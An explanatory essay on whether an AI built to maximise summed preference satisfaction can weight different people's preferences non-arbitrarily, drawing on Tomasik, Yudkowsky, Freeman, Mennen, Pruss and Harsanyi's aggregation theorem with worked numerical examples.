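# Preference utilitarianism for a Friendly AI and the problem of weighting preferences

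## What would an AI guided by preference utilitarianism maximise?

Preference utilitarianism holds that the best outcome is the one that most satisfies preferences, summed across everyone. One proposal for a Friendly AI is to make this its goal. "Friendly AI" is the researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky's early term for a highly capable AI whose goals are good for humanity; in *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, he used "Friendly" to mean benevolent. Most researchers now speak of AI alignment instead, and preferences are still central to it. According to *Constructive Alignment* (2026), much of the AI safety literature treats preferences as a target for a system to infer and then optimise. The paper criticises this approach, partly because preferences change and an AI can change them.

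To sum people's preferences, the AI needs a weight for each person, which sets how much that person's preferences count relative to everyone else's. Preferences do not come with weights, so somebody has to supply them. Whether the proposal can work depends largely on whether anyone can do that without being arbitrary.

### Preferences and utility functions

Someone who prefers outcome A to outcome B would rather the world were A, but may never feel the difference between the two. Tomasik (2006), in *Hedonistic vs. Preference Utilitarianism*, gives the examples of a monk who fasts for two weeks in pursuit of a higher calling and deep ecologists who want nature to stay untouched even where no human will see it. Jeremy Bentham's original utilitarianism takes account of such wishes only through the happiness or suffering they produce.

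To add preferences up, an AI first has to turn them into numbers. A utility function assigns a number to every outcome in such a way that the agent prefers whichever option has the higher expected number (the average over the possible outcomes, each counted by its probability). In the 1940s the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern proved that such a function exists for any agent whose preferences among gambles meet four conditions. In plain words:

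- The agent can compare any two gambles. It prefers one of them or finds them equally good.
- Its preferences do not run in a circle. If it prefers A to B and B to C, it prefers A to C.
- Nothing is infinitely good or bad. If it ranks A above B and B above C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B.
- A shared side-chance makes no difference. If it prefers A to B, it also prefers a coin toss between A and C to a coin toss between B and C, whatever C is.

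We can also use the condition about gambles between A and C to find the numbers. Suppose Ann would most like a job in Lisbon, then to keep her present job, and would least like to be unemployed. We give Lisbon the number 1 and unemployment the number 0. We then ask her what chance of getting the Lisbon job, with unemployment as the alternative, would be exactly as good as keeping her present job. If she answers 70%, keeping her present job gets 0.7. This number measures something real about Ann, namely the risks she would take. Actual people break the four conditions often enough that any utility function for them is an idealisation.

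The 0 and the 1 were arbitrary. If we multiply all three numbers by 100 and add 20, Lisbon becomes 120, the present job 90 and unemployment 20, but Ann still makes the same choices between any gambles. Multiplying a utility function by a positive number or adding a constant to it is called *rescaling*, and it does not change the preferences the function represents. So, as Tomasik notes, having a utility function for each of two people is not enough to compare their utilities.

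### The weighted sum

With a utility function for each of n people, a preference-utilitarian AI would maximise

W(x) = w1·u1(x) + w2·u2(x) + ... + wn·un(x)

Here x is an outcome the AI could bring about, u1(x) is the number that the first person's utility function assigns to that outcome, u2(x) is the second person's number, and so on. The AI multiplies these numbers by the weights w1 to wn and adds the results. W is the AI's own utility function. When the AI is unsure what its actions will lead to, it takes the action with the highest expected W.

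In an example from Tomasik, Chris believes that he has a duty to build domino towers, Dorothy's only goal is to prevent them, and nobody else exists. Tomasik supposes that Dorothy holds her belief twice as strongly as Chris holds his, and concludes that it is best to prevent the towers. If each utility function runs from 0 to 1, with a weight of 1 for Chris and 2 for Dorothy, then W = 1 with a tower and W = 2 without one. Equal weights would produce a tie, and raising Chris's weight to 3 would make building the tower the better outcome. The result therefore depends on the ratio of the weights, which Tomasik stipulates. Chris and Dorothy's behaviour would not reveal this ratio, because he would build and she would obstruct at every opportunity whatever it was.

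The designer also has to decide who the n individuals are. Leaving someone out is equivalent to giving them a weight of zero, and those included need not all be human. Tomasik counts a mouse in pain, and would give even a thermostat's "preference" for 22.5 degrees some extremely tiny weight. He also considers a person who would refuse one second of torture in return for eternal bliss. Taken at face value, that preference violates the condition that nothing is infinitely bad, and it would outweigh everyone else's preferences in a sum. Tomasik would treat it as finite but extremely strong, but he does not give the figure an AI would need to calculate the sum.

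### Why designers were drawn to it

Part of the appeal is impartiality. Each person enters W in the same way, and the people who write the program get no special term. Tomasik connects the view with the Golden Rule. He wants his own preferences satisfied, which is not always the same as being made happier, and he reasons that the nicest way to treat others is to extend this to them. Yudkowsky (2004), in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, called the programmers "ordinary shmucks" with no claim to a larger vote than anyone else. The formula alone does not guarantee impartiality, because a large enough weight for one person would make W a dictatorship.

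The other attraction is that nobody has to work out a complete moral code and write it into the machine. In *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics*, Muehlhauser and Helm (2012) argued that human values are complex and hard to specify, and recommended "ideal preference" theories, which look to what people would want under better conditions, such as having fuller information. Yudkowsky had earlier treated human motivation as a sum of a few hundred components, though he did not think human psychology really runs on utility functions. If a programmer copied only ten of these components into an AI, it would act with total disregard for the rest, and might, for instance, keep people from harm at the cost of their liberty. An AI that learns its goal from people's own preferences might pick up the components that no programmer thought to list, although reading people correctly is a large technical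 problem.

Yudkowsky's own plan in that essay, coherent extrapolated volition, was for the AI to act on what humanity would want if people knew more, thought faster and were more the people they wished they were. In his simplest case, Fred asks for box A because he wants a diamond and guesses that it is in there. The diamond is in box B, so Fred's extrapolated wish is for box B. Yudkowsky meant the plan as a starting procedure that could replace itself with whatever people would choose on reflection, and he did not write it as a weighted sum. The AI was to act where people's extrapolated wishes cohere and be much more cautious where they conflict. But it would still have to combine different people's extrapolated wishes, and better information does not determine how. Yudkowsky wrote that a strong, unmuddled preference of 10% of humanity might outweigh a minor, muddled preference of 60%. To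 judge this, an AI needs some common measure of how strong different people's wishes are. By the end of the essay, he had come to think that the starting procedure might not need his rules about coherence.

### Freeman's compassion and respect (2007)

Tim Freeman's design for an AI makes the weights explicit. He discussed it in 2007 on SL4, an early mailing list about superintelligent AI, under the title "Using Compassion and Respect to Motivate an Artificial Intelligence". The AI watches what people do and looks for explanations of everyone's behaviour at once. Each explanation includes a guess at what every person believes and wants, and simpler explanations get more probability. The AI uses these explanations to estimate utilities for each person, then combines the estimates into a weighted average.

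Wei Dai, another contributor to the list, objected that people's utility functions can be rescaled without changing their behaviour, so there is no obvious way to average them. Freeman (2007), in *UCaRtMaAI paper*, answered that utilities in his design are whole numbers with a maximum. If everyone's utility runs from, say, 0 to 1023, "the arithmetic is clear". Many of the multiplications Wei Dai had in mind would produce a number above the maximum, and the program would reject that explanation. But an estimate that uses only the numbers from 0 to 100 still fits after doubling, and then how much that person counts depends on the AI's bias towards simple explanations.

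Each person has two weights. A *compassion coefficient* multiplies whatever the person gains from the AI's action, and a *respect coefficient* multiplies whatever the person loses. Unlike a plain weighted sum, this requires a baseline from which the AI can tell a gain from a loss. According to Freeman (2007), in *Compassion vs Respect; Exponential discounting of utility*, if the two coefficients are equal, the AI behaves like Robin Hood and will take money or internal organs from one person whenever someone else needs them a little more. If respect is far greater than compassion, the AI tends to do nothing, since almost any action harms somebody slightly. Freeman gave the example of his own metabolism, which uses up oxygen that others could have breathed.

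Freeman wanted a ratio high enough that the AI would leave the vast majority of people no worse off, yet low enough that it would still try to prevent most violent crime. He guessed "around 10 or so". At that setting, the AI will hurt one person to help another only if the second gains more than ten times what the first loses. Stopping an assault thwarts the attacker and spares the victim, so the AI steps in only if the assault would harm the victim more than ten times as much as it would benefit the attacker. To set the ratio, Freeman suggested showing the AI videos of violent crime and having it estimate the ratio of the victim's loss to the attacker's gain. This is sensible as engineering, but it cannot justify the comparison between people, because the AI would measure both the loss and the gain on the same 0-to-1023 scale, and a designer had already decided to treat a point on one person's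 scale as equal to a point on the other's.

Freeman's more general defence was that people compare preferences across persons all the time. Everyone will agree, for example, that his desire to stay alive tomorrow is greater than Wei Dai's desire to eat dinner tomorrow. He reasoned that if humans can make such comparisons, then by the Church-Turing thesis (roughly, that a computer can carry out any procedure that a person can carry out step by step) there is an algorithm for making them. This is a fair reason to expect a machine to reproduce the judgements everyone agrees on, but it helps less when two people want the same thing about equally and observers disagree about who wants it more.

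Peter (2007), in *AI Motivated by Compassion and Respect*, a post on the blog Bayesian Investor, objected to the coefficients for a different reason, complaining that Freeman's design "fiddles with parameters" until the results fit present intuitions. Freeman had worried, for example, about whether the AI would pay the grocer. Peter replied that if property rights serve human utility, an AI that maximises human utility will work that out. This is a good argument against protecting particular institutions by hand, but it does not get rid of the parameters, because "human utility" in Peter's sense is already a total over people, and setting every coefficient to the same value is still a choice of values.

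### The average bounded utility maximizer (2012)

Five years later Dolores, a user of the discussion site LessWrong, tried to do without personal coefficients. *Brief Question about FAI approaches* proposed an "average bounded utility maximizer". The AI models each person and runs the models through the future it predicts for each choice. It asks each modelled person how satisfied they are, adds up the answers over time, averages the totals across people, and makes the choice with the highest average. When questioned, Dolores explained that "bounded" meant putting every report onto one universal range before summing, and called the
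method "basically a vote" because each person has an equal, finite share of the machine's utility to spread over possible futures.

In the formula, every weight is 1/n and each ui(x) is a reported satisfaction. Strictly, then, the AI would maximise reported satisfaction rather than preference satisfaction. Dolores accepted this, and said that the system would stop a person from choosing to try heroin if it predicted lower satisfaction in the long run.

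The range is the number chosen by hand in this design. Equal ranges may well be reasonable, but the models' answers don't require them. Dolores suggested a different unit, asking people how satisfied they were in standard deviations from the average. Other users immediately raised objections to bounded scales, which need a separate discussion.

Two of Dolores's safeguards require further numerical choices. To stop the AI from turning people into contented simpletons, each present-day model may veto a future self that it does not recognise as a continuation of itself, and a veto replaces that future self's satisfaction with zero. This makes the rejected future as bad as the worst possible one if satisfaction is measured from 0 to 1, but puts it halfway up the scale if satisfaction is measured from −1 to 1. To stop the AI from mass-producing happy minds that take few resources to make, every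 action must maximise both the utility of all foreseeable minds and the utility of those alive now. One action will seldom maximise both totals, so the AI would need a rate at which to trade one off against the other.

When another user pointed out that a racist could use the veto against a future self who had stopped being racist, Dolores asked whether the user would rather "encode our own morality into our machine". The reply is consistent, and it shows how much Dolores wanted to keep the designers' judgement out of the design, even though the designers had already chosen the range, the zero and the rule for newcomers.

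### The same sum in 2026

This objective is still in use. Halpern and Micha (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, describe alignment as partly a matter of finding fair principles for incorporating the different values people hold, and some current work does so by simple averaging. *Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation* (2026) applies this method to allocating donor hearts. The researchers elicit from each stakeholder a list of numbers for how much each feature of an outcome matters, scale every list to the same overall magnitude, and use the mean as the goal for the allocation policy. They note that the method requires a common normalisation, a single rule that sets everyone's scale, and that other rules are available.

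The choice of rule can change the policy. Suppose outcomes differ in two features, and one stakeholder cares only about the first while another cares about both equally. If "the same length" means ordinary geometric length, their lists of weights are (1, 0) and about (0.71, 0.71), and in the average one unit of the first feature is worth about 2.4 units of the second. If each list must instead add up to 1, the lists are (1, 0) and (0.5, 0.5), and one unit of the first feature is worth 3 units of the second. The stakeholders' preferences are the same in both cases, but a policy that gives up one unit of the first feature to gain 2.7 units of the second is an improvement under the first rule and a loss under the second.

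## Why do preferences not supply their own weights?

In the heart-allocation example, two ways of scaling the stakeholders' lists led to different policies, although nobody's preferences had changed. Every weighted sum of utilities has this problem, and the reason lies in what a utility function is. The argument has four steps:

1. A person's preferences, including their preferences among gambles, fix their utility function only up to rescaling.
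2. If we rescale one person's utility function and leave everyone else's alone, a different option can end up with the highest sum.
3. So two sums that represent exactly the same preferences can recommend different options.
4. So when people disagree, their preferences alone do not determine which option is best.

Ann's job preferences already illustrated step 1. The zero and unit of her scale were free choices, and any two utility functions that fit her preferences differ only in their zero and unit.

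### Mennen's example

Alex Mennen illustrated the other steps in a LessWrong post, *Interpersonal and intrapersonal utility comparisons*, with a world that has three possible states, X, Y and Z. Only two people matter in it, here called Uma and Victor after their utility functions, u and v.

| | X | Y | Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uma (u) | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| Victor (v), small scale | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Sum | 0 | 3 | **4** |
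| Victor (v), large scale | 0 | 2,000 | 1,000 |
| Sum | 0 | **2,001** | 1,003 |

With Victor's numbers on the small scale, Z has the highest sum. On the large scale, which multiplies those numbers by 1,000, Y has the highest sum by a wide margin. Victor's preferences are the same on both scales.

In Mennen's example, Victor reports his utilities in large numbers, and Uma objects that he has cheated by multiplying them. Her objection holds only if the small numbers were the real ones. On either scale, Victor finds Z exactly as good as a coin toss between Y and X. Uma finds Y exactly as good as a one-in-three chance of Z, with X otherwise. Those two probabilities and the order in which each person ranks the states fully describe their preferences here, but they don't determine how Victor's scale compares with Uma's. Mennen concluded that "there is no objective way to resolve this dispute",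 but that anyone who wants to build a preference-utilitarian machine has to resolve it somehow.

We can work out exactly how much depends on the weight. Keep Victor's small scale and multiply it by a weight w. Then:

- Y scores 1 + 2w
- Z scores 3 + w

Y scores higher than Z exactly when w is above 2. In a move from Z to Y, Uma loses two of her units and Victor gains one of his, so the move is an improvement only if one of his units is worth more than two of hers. At w = 2 both states score 5. The large scale amounts to w = 1,000, far above the threshold.

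The same reasoning covers any disagreement between two people. If one person loses a units on their own scale and the other gains b units on theirs, the change raises the weighted sum when the second person's weight divided by the first's is greater than a/b. Either person can therefore win, depending on the weights. For n people, there are n − 1 such ratios to set, and no information about what anybody would choose determines any of them.

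Preferences alone do settle some questions. X loses at every positive weight, because both people like it least. Adding a constant to Victor's function also leaves the ranking unchanged, since it changes the totals for X, Y and Z by the same amount. The choice of weights matters only when people want different things, but those are the cases in which an AI needs a rule for combining preferences.

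People presumably have preferences about the weights too, but to combine those preferences, the AI would again need a weight for each person. If Uma understands the formula, she will want w to be below 2, and Victor will want it above 2, which repeats their disagreement about Y and Z.

### What "equal weights" leaves open

Giving Uma and Victor equal weights does not ensure that the AI treats them alike, because the result depends on the scale of their numbers. If both weights are 1, the AI chooses Z when Victor's numbers are on the small scale and Y when they are on the large scale. "Equal weights" therefore means nothing until somebody has fixed the scales, just as adding one yen to one dollar does not treat the two currencies equally. Banks can look up an exchange rate between yen and dollars, but Uma's and Victor's choices do not provide a rate for converting between their scales.

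Leaving the weights out of the formula doesn't avoid the choice either, because that sets them all to 1 on whatever scales are in use. When a commenter under Mennen's post worried that people could exploit a sum, Mennen replied that the weights could be adjusted and that "there's no such thing as an unweighted sum".

### Two decisions inside one number

The word "weight" can hide two different decisions. One is about the unit: how strong a preference does one step on Victor's scale stand for, compared with one step on Uma's? The other is about moral importance: if two preferences are equally strong, does it matter whose they are? We can write a person's weight as a product,

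w = s × m

where s converts that person's units into a common unit of strength, and m is how much a preference of a given strength counts when it is theirs.

Suppose a designer gives Victor's small scale a weight of 3, so that Y beats Z by 7 to 6. The designer may believe that one step on Victor's scale represents as strong a preference as three steps on Uma's, and count the two people equally, so s = 3 and m = 1. Or the designer may believe that the steps are equally strong, but count Victor three times because he paid for the AI, so s = 1 and m = 3. The AI behaves identically either way because the sum uses only the product of s and m. But the first designer could be wrong about Victor's psychology, while the second is favouring Victor over Uma.

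The impartiality that attracts people to preference utilitarianism concerns m. A designer can set m to 1 for every human being, including the programmers, and still not know what s should be. In Freeman's design, the compassion and respect coefficients set moral importance, and the scale from 0 to 1023 fixes the unit.

One can also accept a comparison of strength and reject the moral conclusion. A utility monster is an imaginary individual whose preferences count for so much that a sum favors sacrificing everyone else to them. In the discussion under *Humans are utility monsters*, another LessWrong post, a commenter was willing to grant that such a creature experiences enormous amounts of utility and that we can compare its utility with ours. The commenter then asked why this should affect how much the monster counts in anyone else's utility function. Another comment defined a utility monster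 as something whose happiness the commenter would value above that of a billion people. On that definition, sacrificing the billion is what the commenter wants, so no problem remains, but the definition has already included m in the description of the monster. A preference utilitarian can reply that impartiality requires equally strong preferences to count equally. This is a perfectly good reply, but it rests on a moral claim that the size of the monster's preferences does not establish.

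A designer could skip the distinction for Uma and Victor and adjust each w until the AI's choices look right. That would be hopeless for eight billion people, and every newborn would need a new number. A rule for s, with m = 1 for everybody, would at least give the next person a weight without anyone looking at what that person wants.

### The same problem inside one person

Mennen showed that the problem of weighting preferences matters even to someone who has no interest in utilitarianism and only wants an AI to serve a single user, if that user's preferences are uncertain.

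In his example, you know that you prefer C to B and B to A, but you are unsure how large the gaps are. There is a 50% chance that your preference for C over A is twice as strong as your preference for B over A, and a 50% chance that it is ten times as strong. You can have B for certain, or a lottery with a 20% chance of C and an 80% chance of A.

To calculate an expected utility, you average over the two possibilities, which requires a unit. You can set A to 0 and B to 1, which makes C worth either 2 or 10. You can also set A to 0 and C to 1, which makes B worth either 0.5 or 0.1.

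| | A = 0 and B = 1 | A = 0 and C = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| B for certain | 1 | **0.3** |
| The lottery | **1.2** | 0.2 |

The lottery is better with the first unit, and B is better with the second. Your beliefs about your own preferences are the same in both columns.

This is because the two possibilities behave like two people who disagree. If the margin is twofold, you should take B, because the lottery is worth only 0.4 when B is worth 1. If it is tenfold, the lottery is worth 2, so you should take the lottery. Changing from the first unit to the second divides the twofold utility function by 2 and the tenfold one by 10, which cuts the tenfold function's relative weight by four-fifths. The lottery is the better choice overall only if the tenfold function has more than 0.6 times the weight of the twofold one, measured in the first unit. The first column gives it a relative weight of 1, which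 favours the lottery, and the second gives it 0.2, which favours B. The 50% probabilities do not settle the weighting, because they give only the chance that each utility function is yours, not how a unit of one compares with a unit of the other.

Mennen pointed out that this affects any agent with moral uncertainty, including a "value loading" agent, an AI that learns its values instead of having them written in from the start. Freeman's AI has many competing explanations of each person's behaviour, so it would have to combine several possible utility functions for Victor before comparing him with Uma.

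Mennen considered measuring everything in terms of familiar options. If you choose between A and B every day and have hardly thought about C, most of your uncertainty is probably about C, so it seems reasonable to treat the gap between A and B as the fixed unit. That favours the first column. He found the idea promising but hard to make precise, and it doesn't help when B and C are both unfamiliar.

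The single person does have one advantage over the crowd, which is that further investigation can show which utility function is right. You can work out what chance of C, with A otherwise, would be exactly as good as B. The answer will be 50% if the twofold margin is right and 10% if the tenfold margin is right. You can then discard the wrong utility function, so you don't need to add the two together. However well the AI comes to know Uma and Victor, it can't discard either one's utility function, and it will still have no exchange rate between them.

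### A concession on LessWrong

People who favor a preference-satisfying AI have admitted the difficulty. In a LessWrong thread about metaethics, one participant described adopting the philosopher Peter Singer's preference utilitarianism and becoming a vegetarian as a result. The participant wrote that the moral ideal is to give one's own utility a weight of 1.0, the same as anybody else's. This is equal weighting again, which requires a common scale for comparing people's utilities. When discussing liver donation, the participant assumed such a scale without comment by supposing that the donor would lose exactly as many units as the recipient gained.

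A second participant asked about a friend who wants to kill stingrays to avenge a television presenter who died from a sting. The first participant replied that preferences would have to be weighted by how important they are to the person, but that anybody could then become a utility monster by wanting stingrays dead badly enough. On reflection, the first participant thought this was a good enough reason to abandon preference utilitarianism.

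The second participant had won the argument, but thought it was for a bad reason. A Friendly AI that cares about people's desires needs a solution to utility monsters anyway, so it would be better to look for one than to give up. But in the same comment, the participant agreed that preference utilitarianism "doesn't free you from choosing how to weight the preferences". This concession is more telling because the participant believed that the only reasonable thing for a Friendly AI to want is some average of what the people it serves want.

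The commenter also worried that preference utilitarians have to divide themselves into one part whose preferences go into the weighted sum with everyone else's and another part whose preference is the weighted sum itself. The commenter called this distinction artificial because there is only one person. Someone who wants a quiet evening and also wants to maximise total satisfaction has two competing desires, and no formula separates them.

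The worry is much less serious for a machine. As the same participant had noted earlier, an AI has no desires of its own when its designers first set up its utility function, so it can add up preferences without including any of its own. The designers are in a more awkward position because, until the AI is running, they choose the weights for a sum that includes their own preferences.

Earlier in the thread, the first participant had suggested a way around the choice. The participant thought that the exact measure we maximise is not usually that important, and that it would be better to agree on desiderata, the general properties an acceptable measure should have, but did not name any. The exact measure is important when the decision is close. At weights of 5 and 50, Victor gets Y either way, but at weights of 1.9 and 2.1 the outcomes differ.

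### Armstrong's charge

The AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong argued that utility functions have no natural common scale, so adding up people's utilities requires first making an essentially arbitrary choice for each individual, unless a theory brings its own method of comparing people. He called standard total utilitarianism "an arbitrary sum of ill defined, non-natural objects".

The formal argument works only against preference utilitarianism, as some LessWrong readers replied to another who thought it decisive against every kind of utilitarianism. Hedonistic utilitarianism adds up happiness and suffering. If pleasure is something that happens in a brain and has a size of its own, then multiplying someone's pleasure by 1,000 describes a different brain, while multiplying Victor's utility function by 1,000 changes nothing about Victor. Hedonists still have to say what makes one brain's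 pleasure twice as great as another's. A sceptic in the same discussion asked whether a pleasure involving ten times as many neurons is ten times as much pleasure, and doubted that neuroscience alone could answer.

The rest of the argument depends on the "unless" in Armstrong's charge. The choice for each individual would no longer have to be arbitrary if something other than preferences gave us a way to compare people.

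### Desires may have a strength that preferences lack

In *Desire, preference, and utilitarianism*, the philosopher Alexander Pruss (2025) suggests that the missing information might be in the strength of our desires. His example has only two possible states, eating a brownie and eating ice cream, and you and he both prefer the brownie. If offered gambles between the two, each of you will take the gamble with the higher chance of a brownie. Your preferences match completely, so they contain no information that could distinguish you. But he may want the brownie a lot and you only a little. In that case, if there is one brownie and one serving of ice cream, a utilitarian should give him the brownie.

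Pruss concludes that a utilitarian has to count desires, and that desires are more than preferences. A preference ranks options, and rescaling the utilities that represent it doesn't change the ranking. A desire also has an intensity, and doubling the intensity makes it a different desire.

Pruss adds that preferences lack a zero. This matters only when an action affects who will exist, because a constant added to a person's scale drops out of every comparison when the population is fixed. On the view he is examining, it is good to add people whose desires are on balance satisfied and bad to add people whose desires are on balance frustrated. Suppose that a possible person's life would score 3. If we subtract 5 from every number on that person's scale, the person would still make all the same choices, but the life would score −2. The AI should create this person on the first scale but not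 on the second.

If Pruss is right about desires, step 1 of the scale argument is still true, but preferences are no longer all the evidence there is. There would be a fact about how much each person wants the brownie, and s would be meant to represent it. But choices do not reveal this fact, so an AI that learned about people only by watching what they choose, and assumed nothing further about them, could not discover it.

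Pruss grants that numbers can probably represent a rational agent's preferences, but he doubts that they can represent the mental intensity of a desire, which a utilitarian sum would require. The philosopher Daniel Hausman raises a similar objection in *The Impossibility of Interpersonal Utility Comparisons*. He argues that we know roughly what causes people's preferences, but have no evidence for laws connecting the structure of those preferences to an impersonal measure. Both are doubts about measurement, and neither follows from the scale argument.

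### What would make the weights unprincipled?

Preferences do not determine the weights. Whether this makes every choice of weights unprincipled depends on what "unprincipled" means.

Mennen's example proves that people's preferences do not entail any set of weights. Every set is therefore unprincipled if that means only that preferences do not entail it, but this is a very weak objection. Nobody's preferences entail that an AI should satisfy preferences, that a mouse should count, or that Uma and Victor should have the same moral importance. A preference utilitarian accepts many moral premises from sources other than people's preferences, and a premise about how to compare people could be one more.

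The scale argument does not show that there is no reason to prefer one set of weights to another. That conclusion would make the complaint fatal, but it requires the further premise that only facts about preferences can be reasons for choosing weights, which few people believe. If a designer gave one man a weight so large that the AI ignored the rest of humanity, we could easily explain what was wrong, and the explanation would not be that the designer had misread anyone's preferences.

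An intermediate version of the objection seems to me much harder to answer. On this version, good reasons exclude the absurd weights but leave a range, and the AI's decision depends on which weight in that range the designer happens to pick. In Mennen's example, if there are good reasons to put Victor's weight somewhere between 3 and 10, Y wins whichever weight the designer picks, so the remaining freedom does no harm. If the reasons only narrow it to between 1 and 5, the designer's pick determines whether Y or Z wins.

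An AI acting for a whole population would face many such disagreements, each with its own threshold, and some thresholds would almost certainly fall within whatever range the reasons left open. The objection succeeds only if those cases include decisions that people care about a great deal.

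## Can an AI aggregate preferences without weights?

If good reasons don't narrow the weights down far enough, a designer might look for a way to combine preferences without weights. The AI could prioritise whoever is worst off, or hold a vote. In *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility*, Harsanyi (1955) proved a theorem that rules out many such methods. If an AI maximises expected utility and never goes against a unanimous preference, it maximises a weighted sum of preferences, whether or not its designers programmed it to.

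### Harsanyi's theorem

The theorem has three premises:

1. Each person's preferences among gambles meet von Neumann and Morgenstern's four conditions, so each person maximises the expected value of some utility function.
2. The AI's preferences meet the same four conditions.
3. The AI respects the Pareto condition. If everyone prefers one option to another, so does the AI, and if everyone finds two options equally good, so does the AI. The options include gambles.

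It follows that the AI ranks all options by a weighted sum of people's utilities, with a weight for each person. Mill and Sidgwick had taken adding utilities for granted. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk (2025), in *Harsanyi's Utilitarian Theorems without Tears*, credit Harsanyi with the first compelling arguments for it.

Their proof for two people uses little more than coin tosses, and we can adapt it to Uma and Victor. We scale each person's utility from 0 for their worst outcome to 1 for their best, and write (a, b) for an outcome with utility a for Uma and b for Victor. We scale the AI's own utility function, W, to be 0 at (0, 0) and 1 at (1, 1).

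**Step 1: separate the two people.** Compare two coin tosses. One gives (a, b) on heads and (0, 0) on tails. The other gives (a, 0) on heads and (0, b) on tails. In both, Uma has a half chance of a and a half chance of 0, and Victor has a half chance of b and a half chance of 0. Each finds the two tosses equally good, so the AI must too. Since the AI maximises expected utility,

½W(a, b) + ½W(0, 0) = ½W(a, 0) + ½W(0, b)

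and because W(0, 0) is 0, W(a, b) = W(a, 0) + W(0, b).

**Step 2 covers each person separately.** By definition, Uma is indifferent between an outcome worth a to her and a gamble that gives her best outcome with probability a and her worst otherwise. If Victor gets his worst outcome in either case, both people are indifferent between (a, 0) and a gamble that gives (1, 0) with probability a and (0, 0) otherwise. The AI is therefore indifferent too, so W(a, 0) = a × W(1, 0). By the same reasoning, W(0, b) = b × W(0, 1).

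**Step 3: put them together.** Write p for W(1, 0) and q for W(0, 1). Then

W(a, b) = p × a + q × b

which is a weighted sum.

The proof assumes that any outcome for Uma can occur alongside any outcome for Victor. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk point out that the theorem holds without this assumption, but the weights may then not be unique. For example, if Uma and Victor wanted exactly the same things, every way of dividing the weight between them would produce the same choices.

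The weights came in at the end of step 2. The number p is the AI's utility for giving Uma her best outcome and Victor his worst. To find it, we would look for an equally good gamble that gives both of them their best outcome with probability p and their worst otherwise. Uma's and Victor's preferences don't determine p, because at any probability strictly between 0 and 1, she prefers (1, 0) and he prefers the gamble. Since W(1, 1) is 1, p and q must add up to 1, but the premises allow p to be 0.5 or 0.99, so the theorem proves that weights exist without determining their values.

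Harsanyi compared this to a rational gambler, who has to act as if he had assigned a probability to every hypothesis, even where he has too little evidence to do so objectively. In the same way, an AI that satisfies the premises acts as if it had compared Uma's preferences with Victor's, even if there is no fact about how they compare. Anyone who watched it choose among enough gambles could work out p.

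### What goes wrong with other rules

Suppose the designers want to protect whoever does worst, so they have the AI maximise the expected value of the smaller of the two utilities. It has to choose between a guaranteed outcome of (0.1, 0.1) and a coin toss between (1, 0) and (0, 1).

| | Sure (0.1, 0.1) | Coin toss |
|---|---|---|
| Uma's expected utility | 0.1 | **0.5** |
| Victor's expected utility | 0.1 | **0.5** |
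| Expected value of the smaller utility | **0.1** | 0 |

Someone ends up with 0 however the coin lands, so the AI values the toss at 0 and picks the guaranteed outcome, even though both people would prefer the toss.

Any penalty for inequality causes the same problem. This AI uses the smaller of the two utilities, which equals their average minus a large penalty of half the gap between them. Even if it subtracted only a twentieth of the gap, it would value the toss at 0.45 and choose a sure (0.47, 0.47), although both people prefer the toss, which they value at 0.5. Each person would lose only 0.03, but neither wanted to give that up for fairness.

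The AI can avoid this mistake by working out each person's expected utility first and then maximising the smaller of the two. It then values the toss at 0.5 and takes it. In the discussion under another of Mennen's LessWrong posts, *Harsanyi's Social Aggregation Theorem and what it means for CEV*, one participant showed how this version fails over a series of choices. Suppose the outcomes are A = (0, 4), B = (1, 1) and C = (4, 0), and the AI is equally likely to have to choose between A and B or between B and C. It picks B in either case, so both people can expect 1. An AI that adds the utilities picks A in the first case and C in the second, so both people can expect 2.

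We can see why by looking for weights that would justify choosing B. If Uma's weight is w and Victor's is 1 − w, then A scores 4(1 − w), B scores 1 and C scores 4w. Choosing B over A requires w to be at least 0.75, and choosing B over C requires it to be at most 0.25, so no single weight justifies both choices. Uma and Victor don't both object to either choice on its own. The AI goes wrong by favouring Uma in one case and Victor in the other, each time gaining one person 1 point and losing the other 3.

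Weights that vary with the subject cause a similar failure. In an example from the same discussion, a woman values a cure for prostate cancer at 10 and a cure for breast cancer at 15, and a man values them at 100 and 150. Both prefer the breast cancer cure. Suppose we count her opinion double on breast cancer, which mostly affects women, and his double on prostate cancer, which affects men. The prostate cancer cure then scores 10 + 200 = 210 and the breast cancer cure scores 30 + 150 = 180. The weighting reverses a preference they share, even though giving more say to the people most affected sounds sensible.

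### Mennen's argument for a Friendly AI

Mennen's post applied the theorem to Friendly AI. The "CEV" in its title stands for Yudkowsky's coherent extrapolated volition. Mennen argued that the obvious way to combine preferences is to agree on a scale for everyone's utility functions and add them up. Mennen wrote that people who dislike this, usually because of utility monsters, had "better learn to like it", because any alternative can lead the AI to a choice that is bad for every member of the population.

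He assumed only that the AI follows strict unanimous preferences, and that at least one such preference exists. The rule about indifference then follows. Suppose that everyone is indifferent between A and B, and that everyone prefers C to D. If we mix a tiny chance of C into A and an equal chance of D into B, everyone prefers the first mixture, so the AI must too. This holds however tiny the chance is, so the AI can't have preferred B to A even slightly. Swapping C and D shows that it can't have preferred A to B either. Harsanyi had originally assumed only the rule about indifference, which allows negative weights, so even an AI that made everyone as miserable as possible would obey it.

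Mennen also answered people who want a separate term for equality. He argued that we value equality because we are averse to risk, and each person's utility function already includes that aversion. Risk aversion explains why people buy insurance, and perhaps why they would vote for a welfare state before knowing how well off they would be. The argument is less convincing for people who think a large gap between two lives is bad regardless of how either person feels about risk. The theorem does not refute their view, but to hold it they must reject at least one of the theorem's assumptions.

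Several commenters thought Mennen had overstated the result. One wrote that anyone who dislikes a theorem's conclusion should be asked which premise they reject, but that Mennen had not stated the premise that the population and its preferences are fixed. Mennen agreed and added it to the post. Another asked why the possibility of a unanimously bad choice should decide the matter without any estimate of how likely or harmful that choice would be, when a weighted sum is itself vulnerable to a utility monster. Someone replied that the AI can multiply the monster's utility function by a small number. That works only if we know who counts as a monster and which number is small enough, and we can't get either from the theorem.

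The same discussion shows how weak the conclusion is. A commenter observed that an AI that adopts the utility function of any one member of the population still follows every unanimous preference. That function is a weighted sum in which all the weights but one are zero. Mennen agreed that being a weighted sum "is not a strong enough requirement to rule out all bad aggregations".

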